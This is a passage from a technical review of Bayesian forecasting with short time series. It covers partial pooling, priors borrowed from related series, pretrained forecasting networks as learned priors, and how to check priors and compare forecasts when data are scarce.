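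The size of this loss is surprising, because precision weighting should protect a long series from a badly centred prior. One likely reason is that the model uses a single prior variance for all the coefficients at a given horizon. If most coefficients are similar across series, that variance will be small, and the prior will shrink the few coefficients that differ between groups too strongly towards its centre.

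The gains look even larger on the shortest series, with errors 10% to 24% of those from separate regressions, but these ratios compare different sets of cases. Each separate regression has 29 coefficients, so Clark and Huber could fit them in only 19% of these short-series cases.

The simulation suits the method well because it had four clear groups whose members responded to shocks almost identically, and real series rarely group so clearly. Clark and Huber also applied the model to 43 American price series, some with only 33 usable observations at the longest horizon and others with more than 500. The model sorted them into six or seven clusters that broadly separated consumer prices, producer prices and business surveys. Nobody knows the true responses of real prices, so this application cannot show how accurate the estimates were.

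The intervals needed a separate correction because regressions for distant horizons have overlapping errors, which the model treats as independent. On the series of 100 to 150 months, the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true response only about 45% of the time. Clark and Huber widened them using an estimate of the overlap, which they averaged over each cluster because the estimate from a single short series is very noisy. Coverage then rose to between 95% and 97%. On the shortest series it was still only 63% at the longest horizons, compared with 25% for separate regressions.

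### Pooling in forecasts of states, countries and sectors

Müller and Watson (2025), in *Forecasting Related Time Series*, tested pooling on forecasts of monthly employment growth in the 50 American states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 sectors of the American economy. Each series had its own autoregression with 12 lags.

The first model used a Minnesota-type prior that treated each series separately. The next used a hierarchical prior instead, which shrinks each series' coefficients towards common values by an amount estimated from the data. Later models added fat-tailed shocks, outliers, changing variances, drifting parameters and a common factor. The table gives the RMSE relative to separate least-squares autoregressions.

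| Data and horizon | Separate priors | Hierarchical prior | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Employment, 6 months | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Industrial production, 6 months | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inflation, 1 month | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, 6 months | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Pooling improved the employment forecasts, made no difference to the industrial production forecasts and made the six-month inflation forecasts 4% worse. The employment data covered 50 states, which gave the prior more series to learn from than the other two data sets did. States also probably resemble one another more than sectors do, since energy prices behave very differently from housing prices. Müller and Watson did not test clusters, which might have helped with the sectors.

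The series were long, so pooling could help only a little. The first employment forecasts used about ten years of data and the last nearly thirty. By Leeb's formula, estimating 13 coefficients adds about 7% to the one-month RMSE for the first forecasts and 2% for the last. For employment, the common factor reduced the one-month error from 0.93 to 0.90, about as much as pooling had. The factor uses a different kind of information from pooling, because it allows a fall in employment in other states this month to change a state's forecast for next month.

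Pooling helped most in forecasting the risk of bad outcomes. Müller and Watson also scored forecasts of the level that employment growth had only a 5% chance of falling below. Six months ahead, the separate priors did 8% worse than least squares on this score, while the hierarchical prior did 11% better. Müller and Watson did not shorten the series, so they did not test how much pooling helps with only two or three years of data.

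### From one long series to one short one

When the forecaster has only one related series and it is long, its posterior is usually too narrow to use as the prior for the short series. Suppose the long series gives a coefficient of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.01, and the short series gives 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. Using the first as the prior for the second gives a posterior mean of 0.998, so the short series has almost no influence. The standard error of 0.01 measures uncertainty about the long series, but the forecaster needs to know how much the two series differ.

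Launay, Philippe and Lamarche (2018), in *Construction of an informative hierarchical prior for a small sample*, model the difference between the long and short series by multiplying each coefficient of the long series by a similarity coefficient. The similarity coefficient is 1 if the two series agree and 0.5 if the short series' coefficient is half as large. In the example, a similarity coefficient with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 would give a posterior mean of 0.84 instead of 0.998.

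The similarity coefficients are partially pooled: they come from a common distribution with an unknown mean and spread. If the summer data show that the short series' coefficients are about half those of the long series, the model will predict the same ratio for the winter coefficients, even before it has any winter data. Another parameter widens or narrows the whole prior. The prior also keeps the correlations between coefficients found in the long series.

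Launay and colleagues applied this to French electricity demand. Their model has separate equations for each half-hour of the day, with terms for the season, the type of day and the temperature, and it normally needs four or five years of data. The long series ran from July 2004 to July 2010. The short one covered nearly the same customers, and they estimated the model from six to 12 months of its 2010 data. The table shows the average percentage error of their forecasts for the first half of 2011.

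| Months of data | Vague prior | Prior from the long series |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 224% | 3.6% |

With a full year of data, the long series made little difference. With only July to December, the model with the vague prior had no information about demand from January to June, and its forecasts were useless. Yet it fitted the estimation data better, with an average error of 1.34% compared with 1.44% for the model with the informative prior.

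Launay and colleagues also compared their method with standard ones. With 125 days of data and 28 days to forecast, the average error was 3.1% for their prior, 5.8% for the best alternative and 6.9% for ARIMA. The other methods did not use the long series, so the comparison mainly shows how useful that series was. A model fitted to the long series and then rescaled would have been a stronger comparison, and it might have done well because the customers were nearly the same. When Launay and colleagues used a less similar group of customers, representing about half the demand, the similarity coefficients were further from 1 and more spread out, and the forecasts were less accurate.

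In a simpler simulation, with counts instead of a time series, fixing the prior's parameters at the long sample's estimates worked best when the two samples had identical parameters. When the parameters differed, this approach did worse than a vague prior. The similarity coefficients worked well in both cases.

### Borrowing a season from the weather

The long series can measure something different from the short one. Tim Radtke, a data scientist, wrote a case study about forecasting two years of daily bike sales from about three months of history. For the sales data, he used hires from a bike-sharing station in New York, beginning in July 2013. Three months of data cannot show a yearly pattern, but people cycle more in summer, and temperature records go back for years.

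*short time series pymc*, a programming notebook, reproduces the study with 106 days of data. It first fits a yearly curve, made of six pairs of sine and cosine waves, to the logarithm of the expected temperature measured from its lowest value. The posterior means and standard deviations of the 12 wave coefficients then define the priors for the same coefficients in the sales model. The sales model also includes day-of-week effects, a slight trend and some dependence on recent sales.

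The sales data hardly changed the borrowed coefficients. The two largest were −0.248 and −0.547 in the temperature model and −0.250 and −0.545 in the sales model, with standard deviations of about 0.01 in both. The seasonal part of the forecast was therefore almost the same as the temperature curve. The trend coefficient also stayed at its prior value of about 3% a year.

This is the direct transfer that Launay and colleagues warn against, and its results depend on choices unrelated to bikes. The two largest coefficients imply that expected sales at the summer peak are about 3.3 times those at the winter low. If the lowest temperature in the records had been ten degrees lower, the same method would have given a ratio of about 2.3. The curve also fixes the date of the peak, so if bike sales lag a month behind temperature, the forecasts would be up to 36% too high at one time of year and up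 to 27% too low six months later. Separate similarity coefficients for the curve's height and timing would express this uncertainty and widen the forecast intervals.

*Modeling Short Time Series with Prior Knowledge*, Minimize Regret's summary of the case study, reports a drastic improvement on common accuracy measures over the default settings of two forecasting packages. The notebook gives no accuracy figures, but its plots of four standard models show that none captured both the weekly and the yearly pattern. A forecaster with three months of data needs outside information about the rest of the year, but one successful series is not enough to tell how often temperature would be a good guide.

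Software can now fit the long and short series together, but how the model defines the trend affects how much the short series can contribute. vangja's *Advanced Transfer Learning Options*, the manual for one such package, gives the example of a long series from 2012 to 2017 and several short series covering only the last three months of 2017. By default, the model defines each trend by its slope in 2012, before the short series start, so the pooled slope comes almost entirely from the long series. Defining the trend by its slope at the end of 2017 would let the short series inform the pooled slope.

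### Forecasting networks as learned priors

Partial pooling requires a model for each series and a new calculation whenever the data change. A neural network can instead learn from a large collection of series in advance. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reviews these pretrained networks, often called foundation models. In zero-shot forecasting, such a network uses the history of a series that was not in its training data to forecast that series, without changing its parameters.

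The two-value example of Spanish growth shows why this resembles Bayesian forecasting. With φ equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and growth 3 points above its average in one year and 2 points above in the next, Bayes' rule gave a forecast of 1.04 for the third year. Simulation gives the same answer:

1. Simulate a million series that start 3 points above average, half with φ = 0.3 and half with φ = 0.7.
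2. Keep those whose second value is close to 2. About 55% of them will have φ = 0.7, because that value produces such an outcome more often.
3. Average the third values of the series that remain. The result is 55% of 1.4 plus 45% of 0.6, or 1.04.

Suppose we now train a network on all million series to predict the third value from the first two with the smallest average squared error. For any history, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the values that followed that history in the simulations. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict 1.04 here, without calculating a posterior. In general, if the simulations draw the parameters from a prior and the data from a model, the best possible network reproduces the mean of the Bayesian predictive distribution.

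With a different loss, the network also learns the spread of the predictive distribution. The pinball loss for the 90th percentile penalizes an outcome above the forecast nine times as heavily as one the same distance below, so the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is that distribution's 90th percentile. Montero-Manso and Scharth used the same principle to estimate parameters, and their network came close to a Bayesian estimate.

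The collection of training series acts as the prior, and the network's parameters store both the prior and an approximate rule for updating it. The heavy computation happens once, during training. With only two past values, many simulated series share nearly the same history, but with a hundred, no two do, so the network has to generalize from similar histories. For a series unlike any in the collection, the network has no training examples to guide it, and its forecast may not be close to what Bayes' rule would give.

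Many networks train on real series instead of simulated ones. Their prior is then the mix of sales, traffic, weather and energy data the developers collected. *MACROCAST* points out that economic and financial series are only a small fraction of the usual collections. Such a prior has no formula to read, so a forecaster can only examine it by giving the network series and looking at its forecasts.

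### A network trained on simulated economies

MACROCAST trains in two stages, and neither uses a conventional collection of real series. The first uses about ten million artificial series of up to 2,048 observations, including trends with seasons, sudden steps, isolated spikes and processes that return to an average. The training program cuts each series at a random date, and the network learns to forecast nine percentiles of what follows. The network thereby learns a broad prior over time series. It has about one million parameters, and this stage takes about a day on one graphics processor.

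The second stage narrows the prior and brings it closer to economic data. For each month of the test period, the modellers use the American data as published at that time to generate 2,100 artificial panels of 400 months each. Of these, 500 come from Bayesian VARs, 300 from models with a few common factors and 400 from separate autoregressions. The other 900 consist of blocks of the published data in random order. The network then trains for another nine minutes.

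The Bayesian VAR's Minnesota prior shapes the coefficients of the simulated economies, and the network learns to forecast data from those economies and the others in the mix. This training therefore resembles model averaging, with weights set partly by the number of panels from each source. The simulations appear to treat each model's estimated coefficients as the true ones, and so ignore uncertainty about them. Simulating every panel with a fresh draw of the coefficients from the posterior would approximate Bayesian forecasting more closely.

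### Networks against Bayesian VARs

The comparison covers MACROCAST, a Bayesian VAR, a factor model and two larger pretrained networks, Chronos-2 (about 120 million parameters) and Moirai2-Small (about 10 million). Each model forecasts 123 monthly American series from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding the first half of 2020. The table gives the RMSE relative to an AR(1), and its first two columns show the median over all the series.

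| Model | All series, 1 month | All series, 12 months | Employment, 1 month | Unemployment rate, 1 month | Interest rate, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.029 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 1.557 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.007 | 0.873 | 0.938 | 1.576 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.983 | 1.003 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.896 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.958 | 0.863 |

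For the median series, MACROCAST's error was about 2% smaller than the Bayesian VAR's one month ahead and about 3% smaller a year ahead. MACROCAST also beat the AR(1) more often. One month ahead it did so for 86% of the series, compared with 53% for the Bayesian VAR, and a year ahead the shares were about 75% and 17%. But the Bayesian VAR forecast the unemployment rate much better than MACROCAST, and Chronos-2 was slightly better than MACROCAST three and six months ahead on a set of 18 headline indicators.

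The Bayesian VAR was a basic one, with a conjugate prior and constant error variances. Its interest-rate forecasts were 56% worse than those of an AR(1), which suggests that something in the specification suited that series badly. A VAR with changing variances and a more flexible prior would have been a stronger benchmark. All the comparisons use the median forecast, so they do not test the networks' intervals.

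*MACROCAST* reports similar results from two other studies. Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2 was more accurate on average than Bayesian VARs of three sizes, mostly because of its forecasts during crises. Carriero and colleagues (2025) compared several networks with traditional methods and found that combining the two gave the most consistent improvements.

In the study by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues, further training on a short sample of real data made Chronos-2 less accurate for most variables and horizons. They attribute this to overfitting, saying the network lost some of the general patterns it had learned from its large training collection. In Bayesian terms, a few hundred months of data had partly overwritten a good prior. MACROCAST avoids this by training on many artificial panels instead of a single real one.

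The evidence on short histories is indirect. MACROCAST forecast better than the VAR using at most ten years of monthly history, while the VAR used all the data available at each date. But MACROCAST's second training stage had also used the longer data. If the networks do act as learned priors, their advantage over a VAR with a loose prior should grow as the history gets shorter. None of these studies gave the models only two or three years of data, so the size of the advantage on such short histories is unknown.

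### Test data in the training collection

When a network is trained on real series, its training data may include the outcomes it is later tested on. If the data include American unemployment up to 2023, a test on the 2008 crisis partly measures how well the network memorized that period. An ordinary VAR doesn't have this problem, because the forecaster re-estimates it at each date using only earlier data. The risk is greatest for unusual events, which are hard to predict but easy to recognize. Chronos-2's large advantage in crises could therefore come from a better prior or from memorized outcomes.

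A second problem is that statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth within weeks and then revise it repeatedly, on average by more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A network trained on the final figures therefore learns from numbers that forecasters did not have at the time.

MACROCAST rules out both problems in its training, because its first stage uses no real data and its second uses only figures published by the date of each forecast. Any leakage in the tests would therefore favour Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, yet MACROCAST roughly matched or beat them. Its advantage over the Bayesian VAR cannot come from having trained on the outcomes. The design still involves a little hindsight, since researchers had chosen the transformation for each series using the full revised data, but the VAR and the other models benefited from the same choice.

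## When the prior misleads, and how to check it with little data

Partial pooling and pretrained networks both take a prior from other series, so the forecaster has to judge whether it suits the series being forecast. When that series is short, the prior has the most influence on the forecast, but there is also the least data to check it against.

In the earlier AR(1) example, the true φ was 0.6, and a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 made the estimate worse. The forecaster can test such a prior by checking whether the least-squares estimate is plausible under it. If the prior were right, the estimate would have a variance of V + τ² around the prior mean, so with 12 observations it would fall within 0.60 of that mean 95% of the time. The table shows how often an estimate from a series with φ = 0.6 falls outside this range, revealing the conflict between the prior and the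 data.

| Observations | Weight on the prior | Chance of revealing the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 57% | 50% |
| 50 | 24% | 91% |
| 200 | 7% | over 99% |

Once the series is long enough for the test to detect the bad prior reliably, the prior has little weight. A prior centred on 0.2 is harder to detect. With 12 observations, it is just far enough from the truth to do harm under the break-even condition, but the test detects it only about one time in five.

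### "Vague" priors on variances

A partially pooled model needs a prior for the standard deviation between series, which determines how strongly the model pulls each series towards the group. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared several priors meant to be neutral, using the effects of coaching on test scores in eight schools. He put the realistic upper limit of σ, the standard deviation of the true effects between schools, at about 100 points.

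With a uniform prior on σ, the posterior lay mostly below 20, with a slight tail above. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior on σ² gives 94% probability to values of σ between 0.5 and 5, and the posterior was nearly the same as this prior. An inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior, the default in the examples for the widely used Bayesian simulation program BUGS, distorted the posterior even more. Suppose one school's own estimate is 20 points above the average, with a standard error of 10. The pooled estimate is 10 points above the average if σ is 10, but less than one point above if σ is 2.

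The trouble arises because eight noisy results can never rule out that the schools are all the same, so the likelihood stays high as σ approaches zero. The default prior gives about as much probability to values between 0.1 and 1 as to values between 1 and 10. Suppose, for simplicity, that the data rule out any σ above 10 and favour no value below it. The posterior probability that σ is below 1 is then 10% under the uniform prior and 58% under the default. Replacing 0.001 with one in a million in the default prior, which seems to make it vaguer, raises the 58% to 74%.

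In a model with drifting coefficients, the same default causes the opposite error. It practically rules out steps with a standard deviation below 0.01, so it forces the coefficients to drift, as described earlier. *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022) compared this default with a prior that lets the step variance fall to zero. The choice of prior made little difference for coefficients that really moved, but it considerably changed the stated uncertainty for those that barely moved.

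Gelman recommended the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. With only three of the schools, that prior left a long tail of unreasonably high values, so Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends the half-Cauchy as a general default. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. That choice only makes sense if the analyst has first put the data on a suitable scale. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors gave similar coverage with shorter intervals.

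### Real change or measurement noise

A state-space model divides the movement of a series between real change and measurement error. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, tested whether 100 observations are enough to do this in one of the simplest cases:

x(t) = 0.7·x(t−1) + process shock,  y(t) = x(t) + measurement error

The simulations used measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and seven sizes of process shock from 0.01 to 1, with 200 series for each size. The parameters and the hidden states x(t) were then estimated by maximum likelihood. In 29.6% of the fits, the error in the states was more than 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. These errors were worst when measurement error exceeded the process shocks, which is when a forecaster most needs such a model.

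With process shocks of 0.05, the observed series has autocorrelations of 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11 at the first three lags, whereas an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.23 and no measurement error has autocorrelations of 0.23, 0.05 and 0.01. With 100 observations, each sample autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data can barely distinguish the two models. With 24 observations, the standard error is about 0.2.

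The two models can still give similar forecasts. Suppose the latest observation is 0.3 above average after a run of average values. The true model attributes 0.08 of this to the state, while the AR(1) attributes all of it to the state. Their forecasts for the next period are 0.06 and 0.07 above average. Confusing the two kinds of noise therefore harms an estimate of the current state more than a forecast of the next value.

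Auger-Méthé and colleagues came across the problem while estimating how far 15 polar bears had walked on drifting sea ice. For three bears, the model estimated almost no measurement error in the ice data, although these bears had used the same ice as the others. It also gave them some of the longest distances. With maximum likelihood, the near-zero estimate is at least a warning sign. In the simulations, a Bayesian program with vague priors gave no such estimates, and most of its posteriors had a single peak, but they were still biased.

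Fixing the measurement error at its true value cut the share of bad fits from 29.6% to 5.0%, so an informative prior on measurement error helps a lot here. Taking several measurements in the same period also helps, because those measurements differ only through measurement error. But better measurement cannot replace more periods, because each period adds only one process shock, and even 12 perfectly measured shocks determine their standard deviation only to within about 20%. In *Bayesian inference with tmbstan for a state-space model with VAR(1) state equation* (2021), the prior dominated the posterior for the size of the process shocks when there were few time points, and only adding time points solved this problem.

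A forecaster can check in advance whether a series will be long enough to estimate a model's parameters. *Viewing social isolation as a complex dynamical system* describes how to do this by simulating data of the planned length from chosen parameter values, fitting the same model to the data, and seeing whether the estimates recover those values. If they don't, estimates from real data of that length are unreliable.

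### A prior from a past that has ended

Bušs (2009), in *Economic Forecasts with Bayesian Autoregressive Distributed Lag Model*, forecast Latvian output one quarter ahead, using data from 1995 to early 2009. The model predicts output from its own past and from two output series that are published before the official figure. Bušs fitted it with and without a Minnesota-type prior, and compared the forecast errors in a period of smooth growth and in a period that included a severe slump.

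| Model | RMSE, smooth growth | RMSE, slump | RMSE, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the prior | 0.0171 | 0.0265 | 0.0223 |
| Same model, no prior | 0.0252 | 0.0255 | 0.0253 |
| Seasonal moving-average model, no prior | 0.0160 | 0.0436 | 0.0329 |

The prior cut the forecast error by 32% in the calm period and raised it by 4% in the slump. Bušs searched for the tightness that would have worked best in the slump and found one so loose that the prior had no effect. The best forecasts in the slump relied less on output's past values and more on current indicators.

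This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because Bušs had only about 35 forecasts and chose the prior's settings by accuracy on those same forecasts. The prior also centred the first lag coefficient on 1, which suits a series that behaves like a random walk, although Bušs had already differenced the output series three times.

A break does more damage when the prior concerns the average. In the example of the shop with 24 months of sales, the prior on average sales was worth 25 further months. Suppose a competitor has since opened nearby and lowered average sales by three times the size of a typical monthly shock, and all 24 months come from after the change. The prior then raises the squared error of the estimated average to about 2.5 times its value without a prior. A t prior with three degrees of freedom limits the damage. If the drop estimated from the data alone is three shocks,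 the estimate is 1.7 shocks with the normal prior and about 2.1 with the t prior.

### Simulating series from the prior

A forecaster can check a prior before using any data by drawing parameter values from it, simulating a series from each draw, and judging whether the simulated series look possible. In a 2017 blog post about a paper written with Gelman and Michael Betancourt, Simpson argues that a prior has meaning only together with the model that turns parameters into data.

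The standard normal prior on φ, for example, gives a 13% probability to values beyond 1.5 in either direction. With φ = 1.5, a shock of two percentage points grows to 115 points within ten years, which economists would consider impossible for national growth. A prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 gives those values of φ a probability of about one in 30,000.

The forecaster should compare simulations from the prior with what they know from elsewhere, such as the worst recessions in other countries. Adjusting the prior until the simulations resemble the series being forecast uses the data twice.

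Gelman's half-Cauchy prior for the three schools would do poorly on a strict version of this check. With a scale of 25, it puts 16% probability on σ above the realistic limit of 100. Gelman intended it only to restrain the posterior, and it did that well. Simpson warns in his post that such tails matter more in model averaging, because the marginal likelihood depends on the whole prior, including its unrealistic parts.

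### Refitting under several priors

Several priors may pass the simulation check, and the forecaster can then refit the model under each. Suppose 12 observations give an estimate of 0.7 for φ, the latest value is 2 above average, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

| Prior for φ (mean, standard deviation) | Posterior mean of φ | Forecast | 90% interval | Probability of falling below average |
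|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | −0.7 to 2.8 | 16% |
| 0, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.1 to 2.3 | 28% |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.25 | −0.5 to 3.0 | 12% |
| Flat | 0.70 | 1.40 | −0.4 to 3.2 | 10% |

Depending on the prior, the estimated probability that the next value falls below average ranges from 10% to 28%, even though the intervals overlap heavily. The forecaster should report this range along with the intervals, because it matters to anyone who must act if the value falls below average. Refitting shows how much the forecast depends on the prior, but not which prior is right.

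Priors that give similar forecasts can also give different parameter estimates. In the simulations by Katz and colleagues, the five priors gave about equally good forecasts when the lags were correct, but the 95% intervals from the spike-and-slab prior contained the true constants only 82% of the time.

### Scoring forecasts in time order

Testing forecasts on past data brings in evidence from the series itself. The usual method for data without a time order, leave-one-out cross-validation, removes one observation, fits the model to the rest and scores its prediction of the missing value. In a time series this lets later values help to predict earlier ones. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe an alternative that respects the order:

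1. Choose L, the smallest number of observations that allows a sensible forecast, and fit the model to the first L.
2. Forecast the next observation and record the log score.
3. Add that observation to the data, refit the model and forecast the one after it.
4. Continue to the end of the series and add up the scores.

Refitting the model at every step is slow, so forecasters usually reweight the existing posterior draws. By Bayes' rule, each draw's weight is proportional to the probability of the observations added since the last fit, given that draw's parameters. As observations accumulate, a few draws get most of the weight. Forecasters smooth the largest weights with a Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter measures how uneven the weights are, and refit the model when that parameter exceeds 0.7.

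Bürkner and colleagues tested this on 98 yearly measurements of the water level of Lake Huron, using an AR(4) model and L = 20. The total log score over 78 forecasts was −93.48 with exact refitting and −93.62 with the approximation, which needed only three refits. Leave-one-out gave −88.9, which overstates the probability density of each outcome by about 6% on average.

With 24 months of data and L = 12, there are only 12 forecasts to score, so most forecasters can compute the exact version. Choosing L is harder, because a larger L reduces the dependence on the prior but leaves fewer scores. If L is 0, the total equals the log marginal likelihood and depends heavily on the prior. The early forecasts also use less data than the final one will, so the test favours tight priors slightly more than it should.

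### Comparing with a naive forecast

A model's scores are easier to interpret next to those of a method that needs no model. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, forecast euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020 with an AR(1), with the average of the past ten years, and with a constant 2%, the inflation target. One quarter ahead, the mean squared errors were 0.14 for the AR(1), 0.97 for the average and 1.42 for the constant. Eight quarters ahead they were 1.31, 1.19 and 1.42, so the ten-year average did better than the AR(1).

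Even the sevenfold gap one quarter ahead was hard to establish statistically. The standard tool, the Diebold–Mariano test, takes the difference between two forecasts' losses at each date and divides the average difference by its standard error. The naive forecast was wrong in the same direction for years at a time, so the loss differences at neighbouring dates had a correlation of about 0.85. With the settings that handle such dependence best, one version of the test showed no differences significant at the 5% level, and another showed one only for forecasts one quarter ahead.

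Coroneo and Iacone then simulated two forecasts whose mean squared errors differed by the variance of the unavoidable shocks. The less accurate forecast ignored a useful predictor with persistence φ. The table shows how often one version of the test found a difference at the 5% level.

| φ | 50 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 50 forecasts, equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99.7% | 6% |
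| 0.5 | 58% | 88% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 38% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 26% | 35% |

With strong persistence, the test with 50 forecasts found a difference slightly more often when there was none.

### How many forecasts are enough

Two sensible models usually differ by much less than the forecasts in that simulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, a forecaster needs about

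n = 7.85 · (s/Δ)² · (1 + r)/(1 − r)

forecasts, where Δ is the average difference in loss, s its standard deviation from date to date and r the correlation between neighbouring differences. The table assumes that the better model's errors consist only of the unavoidable shocks, and that the worse model's forecasts differ from the better one's by independent normal amounts.

| Extra squared error of the worse model | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
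|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 25% | 140 | 260 | 420 |
| 10% | 330 | 610 | 990 |
| 5% | 640 | 1,200 | 1,900 |

In the AR(1) example with 12 observations, a well-placed prior improved the one-step forecast by 4%. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 800 forecasts, even if their errors were uncorrelated. A shop with two years of sales cannot produce that many. A chain can produce more by testing the same prior on many shops, although shocks that the shops share reduce the effective number of independent forecasts.

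Tests on few forecasts also need a small-sample correction. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses a standard one even with 204 to 208 inflation forecasts, which it describes as a modest sample. With 24 forecasts, that correction shrinks the Diebold–Mariano statistic by 2% for forecasts one month ahead and by 23% for forecasts six months ahead.

Checking after every new forecast takes more data. In *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), a method that stays valid under continuous checking needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many forecasts as the Diebold–Mariano test to reach the same power. For the betting test of inflation forecasts, a rule from Grob and colleagues raises the required fortune from 20 units for forecasts one month ahead to about 135 for forecasts a year ahead.

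### Is an informative prior too subjective?

If a short series cannot confirm or correct a prior, two forecasters with different priors can reach different forecasts from the same data, and neither can prove the other wrong. An analyst could also choose the prior that gives a convenient answer. Bušs concluded that in times of great economic uncertainty an analyst might be more comfortable without a prior.

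But a forecaster without a prior still has to choose the lags, the variables and the form of the model. Leaving out a lag amounts to an extremely tight prior that its coefficient is zero. In the Latvian data, the seasonal moving-average model, which had no prior, had the lowest error in the calm period and by far the highest in the slump, 71% above the unrestricted model's. Its fixed form failed much worse in the break than the prior did.

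Choosing a vague prior is also a judgement. Simpson writes that "you can only be uninformative if you're also being unambitious". If you leave the prior on a parameter vague, you assume that the data will determine that parameter, which is often false with only eight schools or 24 months of data.

The reply shows that every forecast contains judgements, but not that they are equally safe. Conventional lag lengths offer a handful of options, while the centre and tightness of a prior can take any value, which leaves more room for tuning. Gelman's advice to revise a prior when the posterior makes no sense is reasonable for someone trying to get the model right, but it also lets an analyst steer the result. A prior does have the advantage that others can simulate from it and replace it with their own, provided the forecaster publishes it. The test scores are most convincing if the forecaster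 settled on the prior before calculating them.
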